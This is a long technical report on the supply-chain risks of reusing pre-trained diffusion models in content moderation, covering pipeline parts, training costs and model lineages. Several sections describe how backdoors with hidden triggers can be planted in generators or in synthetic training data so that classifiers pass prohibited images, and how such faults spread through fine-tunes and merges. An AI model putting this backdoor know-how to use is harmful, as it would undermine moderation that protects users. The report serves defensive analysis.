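# Security Risks of Reusing Pre-trained Diffusion Pipelines in Content Moderation and Other Applications

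## Diffusion pipelines and where content moderation uses them

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that makes images by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two well-known families. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Many organisations use third-party weights, which someone else trained or altered. They download them from a model hub (a public site for sharing models, such as Hugging Face) and either run the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of images.

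The same generators are used in and around content moderation, the sorting and removal of material that people post online. This raises the question of whether tampering with a generator before an organisation downloads it could compromise the systems that decide which images are acceptable. Answering this requires knowing something about how these models work, because one kind of tampering uses the ordinary training process and adds no foreign code.

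### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training method in a form that later work still uses. They take a real image, mix it with random noise, and train a neural network to work out what noise went in. The mixture at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here x_0 is the original image, x_t is the image after t steps of noising, and ε is the noise, drawn independently for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar"), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains at step t. A schedule gives each step s a small noise level β_s, and ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1−β_s) up to step t. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02.

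Take one pixel with a brightness of 204 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Ho and colleagues rescale brightness to run from −1 to 1, which turns 204 into 0.6. At about step 207 of their schedule ᾱ_t has dropped to 0.64, so √ᾱ_t is 0.8 and √(1−ᾱ_t) is 0.6. Suppose the random draw ε is −0.5. Then

x_t = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.18

or roughly 150 on the original scale. The pixel has become darker, and nothing in the single number 0.18 reveals how much of that is noise. The network has to infer it from the surrounding pixels. By step 1,000, √ᾱ_t is about 0.006 and practically nothing of the original pixel remains.

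The network is usually written ε_θ, where θ stands for its weights. It takes x_t and t and returns a guess at ε. Training adjusts θ to minimize the average squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² over many images, steps and random draws. If the guess for our pixel is −0.4 when the true noise was −0.5, the squared error is 0.01. Solving the formula for x_0 with that guess gives 0.525, a brightness of about 194 instead of the original 204.

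To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise at step 1,000. The network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts a scaled part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. This repeats at step 999, then 998, and so on. A text-to-image model also receives a numerical version of the user's prompt at every step, which steers the result.

Newer models often change the training method. The image generator in *Z-Image* (2025) uses flow matching, which mixes image and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the difference between the two (the "velocity") instead of the noise. For the pixel above, the halfway mixture would be 0.05 and the target 1.1. *Z-Image* also swaps the labels, so x_0 is the noise and x_1 is the image.

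Under either recipe, the network learns to reproduce whatever regularities the training images contain. The squared error has no term that separates wanted features from unwanted ones, so a faint pattern that an attacker stamped on some of the images counts like any other detail. The attack in *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) exploits this. In its simplest version, the training objective is standard and only the images differ.

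### The parts of a pipeline and who supplies them

The denoising network cannot turn a sentence into a picture by itself. It sits in a pipeline with several other parts, and Hugging Face's *Load pipelines* guide lists seven components for Stable Diffusion v1.5. An older page of the same documentation, Hugging Face's *Pipelines*, notes that the parts of Stable Diffusion "were trained or created independently from each other". Later systems mix home-made and borrowed parts in different proportions:

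| Part | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Z-Image | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP, from OpenAI | Qwen3-4B, an existing language model | a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral |
| Denoiser | its own | its own | its own |
| Autoencoder | its own | borrowed from Flux | its own, newly trained |

The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide the denoiser. Training a good one requires a great deal of text, so developers tend to reuse an existing one. In its *FLUX.2* (2025) announcement, Black Forest Labs credits Mistral's model with supplying the generator's real-world knowledge. In *Z-Image*, the text encoder and autoencoder stay frozen, with their weights unchanged, while the developers train the denoiser. Any flaw in those two parts would therefore pass into the finished product intact.

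An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and expands the latent back into an image at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced running diffusion on these latents, which cuts the computation considerably. A pipeline can work without an autoencoder, but *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that large-scale training directly on pixels converges substantially more slowly.

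Developers also reuse autoencoders outside their original pipelines. The research model in *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) combines Stable Diffusion's autoencoder with Google's T5 text encoder. The *Load pipelines* guide shows developers how to replace Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder with a modified version from another user's account. Unsloth's *FLUX.2 VAE* is a repackaged copy of the FLUX.2 autoencoder, with a notice that it is not an official Black Forest Labs product. None of this is improper, but it means that a pipeline's name does not reliably show who handled each part.

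The sampler, which Hugging Face calls a scheduler, determines how much noise to remove at each step and how many steps to take. It is an algorithm with a short configuration file and no trained weights. It normally comes with the software library, and developers swap samplers freely to trade speed against quality.

A much wider range of people make add-ons. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays frozen. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* describes this as a fast and cheap way to teach a model a new style. ControlNet and similar add-ons use an extra network to make the image follow a given layout. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, Uni-ControlNet, which accepts outlines, depth maps and maps of which object goes where.

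The output filter, or safety checker, is a classifier that checks each generated image before the user sees it. Stable Diffusion's checker compares the image with a fixed set of "not safe for work" concepts. Developers can load the pipeline without the checker, although Hugging Face strongly recommends keeping it in anything open to the public.

Loading code reads an index file that names each part and the library it needs, fetches the files and assembles the pipeline. By default, Hugging Face's loader looks for the latest version in the repository, so a change at the source can reach users who have changed nothing. A local copy avoids that but misses later corrections. Parts of the pipeline can also run remotely. The example code in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* repository sends the prompt to a text encoder on a Hugging Face server and loads whatever the server returns.

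### Moderation and flagging

Article 3(t) of the EU's Digital Services Act defines content moderation as the activities, "whether automated or not", by which online services detect, identify and address illegal content or content that breaks their own terms. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) uses a narrower definition that better suits this report, which covers systems that classify what users post, by matching or prediction, and that lead to a decision such as removal.

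Matching compares an upload with a database of known items. The software reduces each item to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and looks for the same or a similar one. After the Christchurch mosque attack of March 2019, Facebook added hashes of about 800 versions of the attacker's video to a database that it shares with other companies. Prediction handles new material, using a classifier trained on labelled examples to put each item into a category, such as hate speech or spam. A tampered image generator matters mainly to prediction, since matching does not depend on generated training images.

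A flag marks an item without taking it down, but the term has two meanings. In *What Is a Flag For?* (2014), a flag is a user's report that something on a platform is offensive. Gorwa and colleagues count flagging among the "soft" consequences of an automated decision, along with pushing an item down the rankings, and contrast these with "hard" consequences such as blocking and removal.

Wrongly restricted content is easier to discover than prohibited content that was wrongly allowed. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a hosting service to give reasons to a user whose content it restricts and to disclose any use of automated means. The user can then complain, and under Article 20 a larger platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. An image that a classifier wrongly lets through triggers no such notice and is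 reviewed only if someone reports it or a later check catches it, which helps an attacker who wants prohibited images to pass.

### Four points of contact

Moderation uses diffusion pipelines most indirectly when developers generate training data because real examples are scarce. Lu and colleagues describe the common routine, in which developers prompt an existing diffusion model with the name of each category, discard the poor images, and mix the rest with real ones to train the classifier. They add that earlier studies of this routine assume the generator is trustworthy. The company may have removed the generator from its computers by the time the classifier goes into service, and an inspection of the live system would not find it. Lu and colleagues tested their attack on standard object-recognition images, so applying their result to moderation requires a further inference.

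A diffusion model can also clean images before they reach a classifier. People trying to get an image past moderation sometimes make small changes that viewers hardly notice but that cause the classifier to misclassify it. Purification is a defence against this. The defender adds noise to the upload, using the formula above, and then has a diffusion model remove it, hoping to remove the hostile changes as well. The classifier receives only the diffusion model's output, not the original upload.

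Detectors of AI-generated images are in demand because people often fail to recognize such images. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft study whose participants correctly identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time. Some detectors use a diffusion model to reproduce an image, then measure the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the reproduction. Diffusion models tend to reproduce generated images more closely than photographs, so these detectors treat a small error as a sign that the image is AI-generated. Anyone who can alter the model's weights can, in principle, change the reconstruction error.

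The most familiar use of content moderation with diffusion pipelines is filtering the images they generate. Black Forest Labs includes filters for both prompts and images in the FLUX.2 [dev] repository, and its licence requires users to apply filters or manual review. The company's hosted service adds filters from Hive and Microsoft. If a generator with hidden behaviour produced a prohibited image in response to a harmless-looking prompt, the prompt would pass the first filter, leaving the output filter as the only check.

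What an attacker would have to achieve depends on how the generator is used. In purification and detection by reconstruction, the generator takes part in each decision, so a change to its weights takes effect immediately. When the generator supplies training data, the change has to carry through to the generated images and then to the model trained on them, and it could weaken at either step.

### What a backdoor is, in numbers

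A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker chose, such as a faint pattern in an image or a particular word in a prompt. The term is also used innocently, as when Hugging Face tells users that some LoRAs need a "trigger word" before they take effect. These words work in much the same way, through a learned link between a word and a behaviour, but the LoRA's maker lists them on the model's information page rather than keeping them secret as an attacker would.

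Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a backdoor in a classifier works. Suppose a classifier sorts images into "allowed" and "prohibited", and an attacker has made it answer "allowed" whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. If it classifies 940 of 1,000 ordinary test images correctly, its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 94%. If testers then add the trigger to 200 prohibited images and the classifier allows 180 of them, the attack success rate is 90%.

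A third number to report is the share of the same images that the classifier wrongly passes without the pattern. If it passes 12 of the 200, or 6%, the trigger accounts for most of the 90% attack success rate. If the classifier already passed half of all prohibited images, an attack success rate of 60% would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

A company that tested only on ordinary images would see the 94% and have no reason to suspect a backdoor. Attackers aim for this, and Lu and colleagues list high accuracy on clean inputs as one of their design's five goals. For a backdoor in the generator, the attack success rate is the share of triggered attempts that produce the image the attacker wanted.

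### Malicious code, altered weights and ordinary defects

The term "compromised model" has several different meanings, one of which is a model whose files contain malicious code. Some model file formats allow a program to run as soon as software opens the file. Such a program can steal passwords or data even if the model never generates an image. The repository for Stable Diffusion v1.5 offers the weights both in an older format of this kind and in a newer one, safetensors, which holds numbers and their descriptions and cannot carry a program.

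Safetensors does not protect against altered weights. A backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers spread through the model, so a scanner that searches for hostile code will not detect it. A cryptographic hash offers only partial protection. Gorwa and colleagues give the example of software, where the vendor publishes a file's hash and the user computes it again after the download. Any difference shows that the file was modified along the way. If the backdoor was already there when the publisher computed the hash, the two values will match.

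In that case, the user needs provenance, a record of where the model came from and how people changed it, but that record can be incomplete. Wei and colleagues trace backdoors in diffusion models to weak control over training, either because the training data were poisoned or because the developer started from a third-party model that already had a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues observe that anyone can modify open weights after downloading them, with little outside oversight. They are mostly concerned with people who remove safety training, but someone could also add a backdoor and upload the result under a plausible name.

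A pre-trained pipeline can have defects that no attacker planted. Wei and colleagues note that models learn and perpetuate the biases in their training data. Autoencoders lose fine detail when they compress an image, which Lu and colleagues report hindered their attack by blurring the trigger. A moderation team could inherit such flaws from an honest supplier. If a generator mostly drew people in a certain kind of dress in violent scenes, a classifier trained on its images might flag harmless photographs of people dressed that way. The classifier would then fail reliably under a particular condition, much as it would with a backdoor. Anyone who discovered the condition could exploit it, even though nobody chose it, and the team might be unable to tell from the errors alone whether they came from an accident or an attack.

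## What it costs to train a diffusion model or to reuse one

The usual argument for using third-party weights is that training a model yourself costs too much. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) call training "still prohibitively expensive" and say that this draws people to pre-trained models, which gives attackers an opportunity. Their example is a model from Ho and colleagues' 2020 paper that generates images of bedrooms. Li and colleagues say that training it takes more than two weeks on eight Nvidia V100 graphics processors (GPUs), although Ho and colleagues used Google chips that they describe as similar.

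Two weeks on eight GPUs is 8 × 14 × 24 = 2,688 GPU-hours. Even at $2 an hour, a recent rental price for much faster GPUs, this would cost about $5,400. That is a lot for a student but not for a company that moderates a large platform. The argument is stronger for models that can draw whatever a user asks for, and several developers of such models have published their costs.

### Five published prices

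Stable Diffusion cost $600,000 to train, according to a figure Stability AI founder Emad Mostaque gave in 2022. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports the figure and the hardware used. *Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a text-to-image model on a deliberately tiny budget. Yeh (2025), in *Home-made Diffusion Model from Scratch to Hatch*, used four gaming graphics cards to train a model called HDM. Alibaba's *Z-Image* itemises the training cost of a much larger model. In March 2026, engineers at Photoroom, a photo-editing company, gave themselves 24 hours to train a model called PRX and described the result in *PRX Part 3*, a post on Hugging Face.

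The table gives each model's size as its number of weights, also called parameters.

| Model | Size and largest image | Hardware | Price per GPU-hour | Stated cost | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.86 billion, 512 pixels | 256 A100s, about 150,000 GPU-hours | $4 (implied) | about $600,000 | staff, data |
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | 1.16 billion, 512 pixels | 8 H100s for 2.6 days | $3.75 | $1,890 | encoding of captions and images, experiments |
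| Yeh's HDM | 0.34 billion, 1,024 pixels | 4 RTX 5090s for 385 hours | $0.35–0.40 (implied) | $535–620 | captioning, experiments |
| *Z-Image* | 6 billion, 1,000–1,500 pixels | H800s, 314,000 GPU-hours | $2 | $628,000 | data preparation, staff |
| Photoroom's PRX run | not stated, 1,024 pixels | 32 H200s for 24 hours | $2 | about $1,500 | earlier experiments |

Sehwag and colleagues assume that an hour on an A100 rents for $1.50. At that price, Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours would have cost $225,000, or 119 times the $1,890 cost of the model trained two years later. This agrees with the factor of 118 that they report. Dividing Mostaque's $600,000 by $1,890 gives a larger factor, 317, because his figures imply a rent of $4 an hour.

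The rest of the saving came from better methods. The network in this kind of model cuts an image into small patches, and it needs more computation the more patches it processes. Sehwag and colleagues drop 75% of the patches during most of the training. Dropping them before any processing would hide most of the image from the network, so they first run all the patches through a small extra network that mixes information between them. The remaining patches then carry some information about the missing ones. The cheapest comparable approach before this took about 18,000 A100-hours, which they put at $28,400.

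The H100 rental price is also an estimate. According to the supplement to the published version of *Stretching Each Dollar*, H100 prices varied too much between suppliers to be useful. The team instead multiplied the older A100's price of $1.50 by 2.5, because training ran 2.5 times faster on the H100.

They also left out converting captions and images into numbers, on the grounds that a developer does this once and reuses the result. The omission hardly matters for the captions. The supplement gives 3 minutes and 20 seconds per million captions on one H100, so all 37 million would take about two hours and cost less than $8.

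Yeh did this conversion during training, so HDM's 385 hours include it. The $535–620 is the price of renting the equipment for those hours on a marketplace. Buying it would cost $8,000–10,000, but the owner could use it for many runs. Yeh's energy figure of 125 kilowatt-hours looks too low, because it averages a combined 325 watts for all four cards over 385 hours, and a single RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts.

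Photoroom trained PRX on 32 GPUs for 24 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that cost $1,536, which Photoroom rounds to $1,500. The training time was short, but the run still used 768 GPU-hours on some of the best hardware available. The cost also excludes the experiments in two earlier posts, where the engineers worked out which techniques to combine.

Z-Image's developers spent $295,000 on training with small images, $285,000 on larger images and image editing, and $48,000 on final refinements. These sums cover only GPU time for training. The team also built a large system for choosing and describing images, with its own captioning model and a model trained on professional annotators' ratings to score images for beauty. Removing near-duplicates cost only $128 per billion images at the same rental rate, using eight H800s for about eight hours. The training figures exclude the annotators' pay and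 the engineers' salaries. The Decoder similarly suggested in 2022 that staff and data were probably the main costs of Stable Diffusion.

### Why GPU-hours are hard to compare

An hour on one GPU can do several times as much work as an hour on another. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) illustrates this with a comparison to Z-Image. Lens, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 192,000 GPU-hours to train, which is 61% of Z-Image's 314,000. But Lens ran on A100s, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, and Z-Image ran on H800s, which can perform 989.5 trillion. Multiplying hours by speed gives

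(192,000 × 312) ÷ (314,000 × 989.5) = 0.193

so Lens needed about 19% of Z-Image's computation. Even this is approximate, because no training run reaches a GPU's top speed and some fall further short than others. It also leaves out the captions for Lens's 800 million training images, which Microsoft had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write.

Other researchers use other conversion rates. Sehwag and colleagues measured an H100 as 2.5 times as fast as an A100. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of ways to improve already trained image models, uses a factor of three. The top speeds in *Lens* imply a factor of 3.2 for the H800, a close relative of the H100.

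Using a conversion factor of 2.5 to 3.2, Z-Image's training took the equivalent of 785,000 to 1,000,000 A100-hours, five to seven times as many as Stable Diffusion's. Yet Z-Image cost only slightly more to train, at $628,000 compared with $600,000 for Stable Diffusion, because computation became much cheaper between 2022 and 2025. Alibaba used the saving to train a larger and better model.

### The final run and the research before it

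Published figures for training compute normally cover one successful run. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also reports the computing used in the experiments that preceded it. The Princeton team ran more than 300 experiments, changing one thing at a time, to find out which design choices matter in a text-to-image model. These took over 700,000 chip-hours on Google's TPU v6e, a specialised AI chip. A single run of the basic design took 31 hours on a 64-chip machine, or 1,984 chip-hours, so 300 such runs would take about 595,000.

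Training the final model, which has 3 billion parameters, then took 708 hours on a machine with at most 128 chips of another type, or no more than about 91,000 chip-hours. The experiments therefore used at least seven times as many chip-hours as the final run, though this comparison is rough because the chips differ. There is no dollar figure, and Google's research programme provided most of the computers.

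Zeng and colleagues published their code, data sources and settings, so a team that copies their recipe can skip most of the experiments. Its total cost would then be closer to that of the final run. If the team changed the recipe, for instance to handle a kind of image the original developers never considered, it would need to run its own experiments.

### When training from scratch is too expensive

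The cheap models are worse than the leading ones, sometimes much worse. On GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the objects described in a prompt, the $1,890 model scored 0.46, while Z-Image and i1 both scored 0.84. Zeng and colleagues warn that some developers train their models in ways that inflate GenEval scores, and that the scores may not match what people see. Other benchmarks can also miss differences in image quality. Zeng and colleagues' own model comes close to the much larger Qwen-Image on several benchmarks, but they admit that its pictures remain "noticeably inferior in overall visual quality".

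The other low-budget models have limits too. HDM was trained mainly on anime-style images. PRX sometimes produces faulty textures or odd anatomy, which Photoroom attributes to short training and too little variety in the data.

Training is almost free when the task is narrow enough. In *MiniDog*, Esmailizadeh, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a 22-million-parameter generator that draws only dogs, at 256 pixels. On four RTX 3090 gaming cards, the main training took 55 minutes and fine-tuning another 15, or less than five GPU-hours in total. At the rental price Yeh reports for a newer card, that would cost under $2. They wrote *MiniDog* as teaching material, and say that training needs heavy computing only if the aim is "a comprehensive frontier model".

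Li and colleagues' claim holds for an organisation that wants leading quality and has to pay for research, data and staff as well as GPUs. It was already wrong for small or specialised models when they made it in 2024.

For a moderation team, however, the shortage of data is a better reason to reuse a model than the price of GPUs. Teams generate training images because they have too few real ones. MiniDog learned from 26,000 photographs of 20 breeds, or 1,300 per breed, and a team with 1,300 good examples of every kind of prohibited image would have less need of a generator. A general-purpose model is useful because it has already learned from millions of other pictures what people, weapons and flags look like.

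### What models trained from scratch still borrow

"From scratch" usually means the denoiser started with random weights. The developers still took other parts of the pipeline, and often some of the training material, from models someone else had trained.

| Model | Third-party parts in the finished pipeline | Third-party models used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues' model | Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder, a CLIP text encoder | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, for about 15 million images |
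| Yeh's HDM | Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder (modified), Qwen3 text encoder | Pixtral, for captions |
| Photoroom's PRX run | no autoencoder | DINOv3 as teacher, generators behind three public image sets |
| *Lens* | FLUX.2's autoencoder, GPT-OSS as text encoder | GPT-4.1, for captions |
| Zeng and colleagues' i1 | FLUX.2's autoencoder, T5Gemma text encoder | Qwen3-VL for captions, several generators for images |
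| Esmailizadeh and colleagues' MiniDog | Qwen3 text encoder | EUPE as teacher, FLUX.1 for 2,000 images |

PRX works directly on pixels, so it doesn't need an autoencoder. But its training still depended on synthetic images, which make up all three of its datasets, and on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta.

A teacher of this kind looks at each clean training image and produces a list of numbers describing what is in each part of it. The new model has its own internal numbers for the same parts, and the developers train it to make the two sets similar. In simplified form, the quantity that training minimises becomes

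L = L_flow + 0.5 × L_align

L_flow is the ordinary error in predicting how to turn noise into an image, and L_align measures how far the model's internal numbers are from the teacher's. Both PRX and MiniDog use a weight of 0.5. The alignment speeds up training, and the developers discard the teacher afterward.

Someone who inspects the finished pipeline can therefore find a borrowed autoencoder or text encoder, but no file from the teacher, the captioning model or the generators that supplied images. Those would appear only in a good provenance record. None of these projects tested whether hidden behaviour in a teacher or in synthetic images could pass into the new generator. Lu and colleagues' attack passes a backdoor from generated images to a classifier rather than a generator, so the danger to new generators is plausible but has not been demonstrated.

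Developers have good reasons to accept the dependence. Sehwag and colleagues trained one version of their model only on real photographs and another on a mixture that was 40% synthetic. When they compared the images, the second version's were much better and followed prompts more closely. A 2025 conference version of *Stretching Each Dollar* adds that synthetic images alone are enough for high-quality results at this budget. The *Z-Image* team instead trained a classifier to remove AI-generated images from its data, partly to keep the results realistic. The team had a large internal collection to draw on but still borrowed the autoencoder from Flux.

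### What reuse costs the user

Downloading a released model costs almost nothing, but few organisations can use one without adapting it. Adaptation has become cheaper, as has training. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images, an automatic judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* puts the training time for one such method, which teaches models to follow prompts, at about 2,000 hours on A800s. A newer method needed about 90 hours on H100s, which would cost $180 at $2 an hour.

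Someone then has to vet the model. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, assume that a user generates some images, computes standard quality scores and accepts the model if they match what the publisher advertised. The most common score, Fréchet inception distance (FID), measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, and lower is better. It misses much of what a viewer would notice. Sehwag and colleagues' two versions scored 12.72 and 12.66 on FID, and both scored 0.46 on GenEval, although their images were visibly different.

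A more thorough check would be to generate many images and look at them one by one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 1.75 seconds per image on an A100. At that speed, 100,000 images would take about 49 hours and cost $73 at $1.50 an hour. A reviewer who spent two seconds on each image would need 56 hours, so most of the expense would be staff time. If none of the prompts contained the trigger, the reviewer would still see only normal images.

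After deploying a reused model, an organisation has to repeat its checks each time it accepts an update from the publisher. If it keeps a fixed copy instead, it has to watch for reports of problems with that version. Either way, it needs a list of every classifier trained on the generator's images, because a warning about the generator may come long after those images were made.

If such a warning comes, a team that had used the generator to make a million training images would have to replace both the generator and the images. Generating a new million at the same speed would take 486 A100-hours, or about $730. The team would then have to filter the images, retrain the classifier and test it again.

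Replacing a faulty autoencoder could be much more expensive. The denoiser learns to work with the grid of numbers its autoencoder produces, so a replacement that produces a different grid would require retraining the denoiser. For a model like Z-Image, that could mean repeating a large part of a $628,000 training run.

No published training account includes a price for any of this, so comparing that $628,000 with a free download makes reuse look cheaper than it is. The difference is so large for a model of that quality that reuse would probably still be cheaper. The answer is less obvious for a model that costs $1,890 to train, since a few weeks of staff time could cost more than the training.

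### What an attacker pays

An attacker can start from weights that someone else paid to train. Chou and colleagues planted a backdoor by briefly fine-tuning a clean model. Lu and colleagues report that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 took about one GPU-hour, compared with 393 GPU-hours for training a generator from scratch.

Those two numbers need the same caution as the others. The gap looks smaller than it is because the fine-tuning ran on an RTX A6000 and the full training on faster H100s, but it also looks larger because the fine-tuned model covered only 10 categories of image, compared with 200 for the other. Lu and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning took about 20 times less compute per category, though they present this as a coarse indication. A single hour on any hardware is negligible compared with the 150,000 hours that went into the original Stable Diffusion.

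The attacker also has to design a trigger that works and persuade people to download the altered model. Reusing pre-trained weights makes people easier to persuade, because the altered model still generates images about as well as the original. A low training cost doesn't by itself indicate an attack, since honest developers fine-tune models just as cheaply and upload them to the same hubs.

Each user who checks the model has to repeat the same work unless users share their results. If 100 organisations each spent 56 hours looking through images, the search would take 5,600 hours of staff time in total, to look for something the attacker inserted with about an hour of GPU time.

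## How far applications depend on the same third-party weights

The harm a tampered generator can do depends partly on how many organisations use it or something built from it. Most of the public evidence comes from Hugging Face, where uploaders can record which model they started from and the company counts downloads. Two large studies from 2025 use these records, but neither counts the applications that run a given model or gives figures for moderation systems that rely on image generators.

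### Family trees of 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent and how they changed it. The tags cover fine-tunes, adapters such as LoRAs, quantizations (which store the parent's weights less precisely to save memory) and merges (which combine the weights of two or more models). Linking each model to its parent produces family trees, some of them nearly 40 generations deep.

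Black Forest Labs' image generator FLUX.1 [dev] has the most children, meaning models derived directly from it. The most downloaded model is Falconsai's nsfw_image_detection, which detects explicit images and which Laufer and colleagues suggest people may use for content moderation. It is a classifier, so a tampered generator would not affect it directly. But if many platforms use it, an image that evades detection on one would probably evade detection on the others.

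To compare related models, the study used 191,072 links between a parent model and its fine-tune. In 40,922 of these, the parent was itself a fine-tune of another model. About one fine-tuned model in five is therefore at least two steps from its base, so a user who vets only the immediate parent misses part of the model's history.

The trees contain only the relationships that uploaders recorded. There is about one fine-tuning link for every ten models on the site, and the tags don't show whether a model with no recorded parent is original or its uploader left the parent out. The trees also miss components borrowed from other models. Microsoft's Lens and Princeton's i1 both use the FLUX.2 autoencoder, but each team trained its own denoiser, so a tree based on parent models would show the two as unrelated.

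Derived models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. A parent's model card, the page that describes the model, is on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Licences change in 15% of the recorded cases, often from a restrictive licence to a permissive one that the parent's terms may not allow. A user at the end of a long chain may have little information about where the model came from.

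The site has also grown since this snapshot, to more than 3 million models by September 2026.

### Where the downloads go

For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 models accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total.

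Tags were too unreliable for the details, so the team paid annotators to examine 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These models account for about half of all downloads. Diffusion models accounted for 0.1% of this group's downloads up to 2022, then 20% in 2023, the first full year after Stable Diffusion's release. Their share has barely changed since and was 19.5% in 2025. Image generators of all kinds had 23%.

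The annotators also recorded whether each model inherited weights from an earlier one. Supervised fine-tunes received 21% of downloads, models with continued pre-training (more of the general training a base model gets) 16%, and quantized models 4%. In total, 41% of downloads went to models built on another model. The share for models derived more than once is less clear, because Longpre and colleagues put it at 7% but the second-round methods they list add up to 16%. They do not give separate figures for image generators, where the proportion could be quite different.

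Model downloads became less concentrated over most of the period. Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. The share of developers outside the top 20 later rose from about 20% to more than half, even when Longpre and colleagues credited each derived model's downloads to the developer of its base model. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, mostly because of Chinese language models. The most popular model of the final year, DeepSeek-R1, had only 2.8% of downloads. On these figures, no one base model underlies most downloads, though a fault in a popular one could still affect a very large number of users.

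### Why downloads do not count deployments

Download counts can misrepresent how much a model is used. A company could download a generator once, copy it to 200 servers and make a million training images, and this would count as one download. Another company's test program that fetches the same model every night would add 365 downloads a year, even if no customer ever saw an image. Longpre and colleagues found that a popular tool for running language models automatically downloads a small, old Meta model for its own tests, which makes the model look much more popular than it is.

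To reduce this problem, they often count a download only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. But the creation date on Hugging Face is the upload date. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, ranked second among models listed as created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 2.4% of downloads, and another copy labelled an archive had 1.1%. Both entries must be re-uploads that the filter counted as new. Some of those downloads may come from people who still choose the model, and some from old software that someone pointed to a new address.

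Public download counts are even weaker evidence, because they cover only the past 30 days. Falconsai's detector, which ranked first in Laufer and colleagues' data, is in neither of the top-ten lists that Longpre and colleagues published. Their filters may explain part of the difference.

### One family, from base model to application

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an unusually well-documented family. Its developers started with the weights of version 1.2 and trained them for another 595,000 steps, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* for a version converted to run on Apple devices. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, studied several of its descendants, including a fine-tune called DreamShaper-8 and merges of DreamShaper-8 with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Suppose a moderation team used one of these merges to make training images for a classifier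 that detects violence. The whole line would be:

Stable Diffusion 1.2 → Stable Diffusion 1.5 → DreamShaper-8 → merge with Stable Diffusion 1.5 → training images → violence classifier

The last two steps are hypothetical, but the models are real. The simplest kind of merge takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

θ_merge = (1−w)·θ_A + w·θ_B

Here θ_A is a weight in Stable Diffusion 1.5, θ_B is the same weight in DreamShaper-8, and w is DreamShaper-8's share of the mixture. If θ_A is 0.50, θ_B is 0.58 and w is 0.25, the merged value is 0.52.

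Suppose an attacker had added 0.04 to this weight before the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and fine-tuning left the addition in place. The two parents would have 0.54 and 0.62, and the merge would have 0.56, which includes the full 0.04. If the attacker had tampered only with DreamShaper-8, the merge would have 0.53, which includes just a quarter of the change. Merging dilutes a fault that only one parent has, but not one that both share. A real backdoor involves many weights, and its strength may not change in proportion to them, so only an experiment can show whether the behaviour survives.

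The autoencoder can follow a different route from the denoiser. Its second half, the decoder, turns the latent into the final image. DreamShaper-8 and another fine-tune, Openjourney, use a different decoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5's, while the merges keep the original. Which models a fault reaches therefore depends on where it is:

| Location of the fault | DreamShaper-8 | Merge with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Openjourney |
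|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser | affected, unless fine-tuning removed it | affected through both parents | affected, unless fine-tuning removed it |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5's decoder | not affected | affected | not affected |
| DreamShaper-8's fine-tuning | affected | affected, but diluted | not affected |

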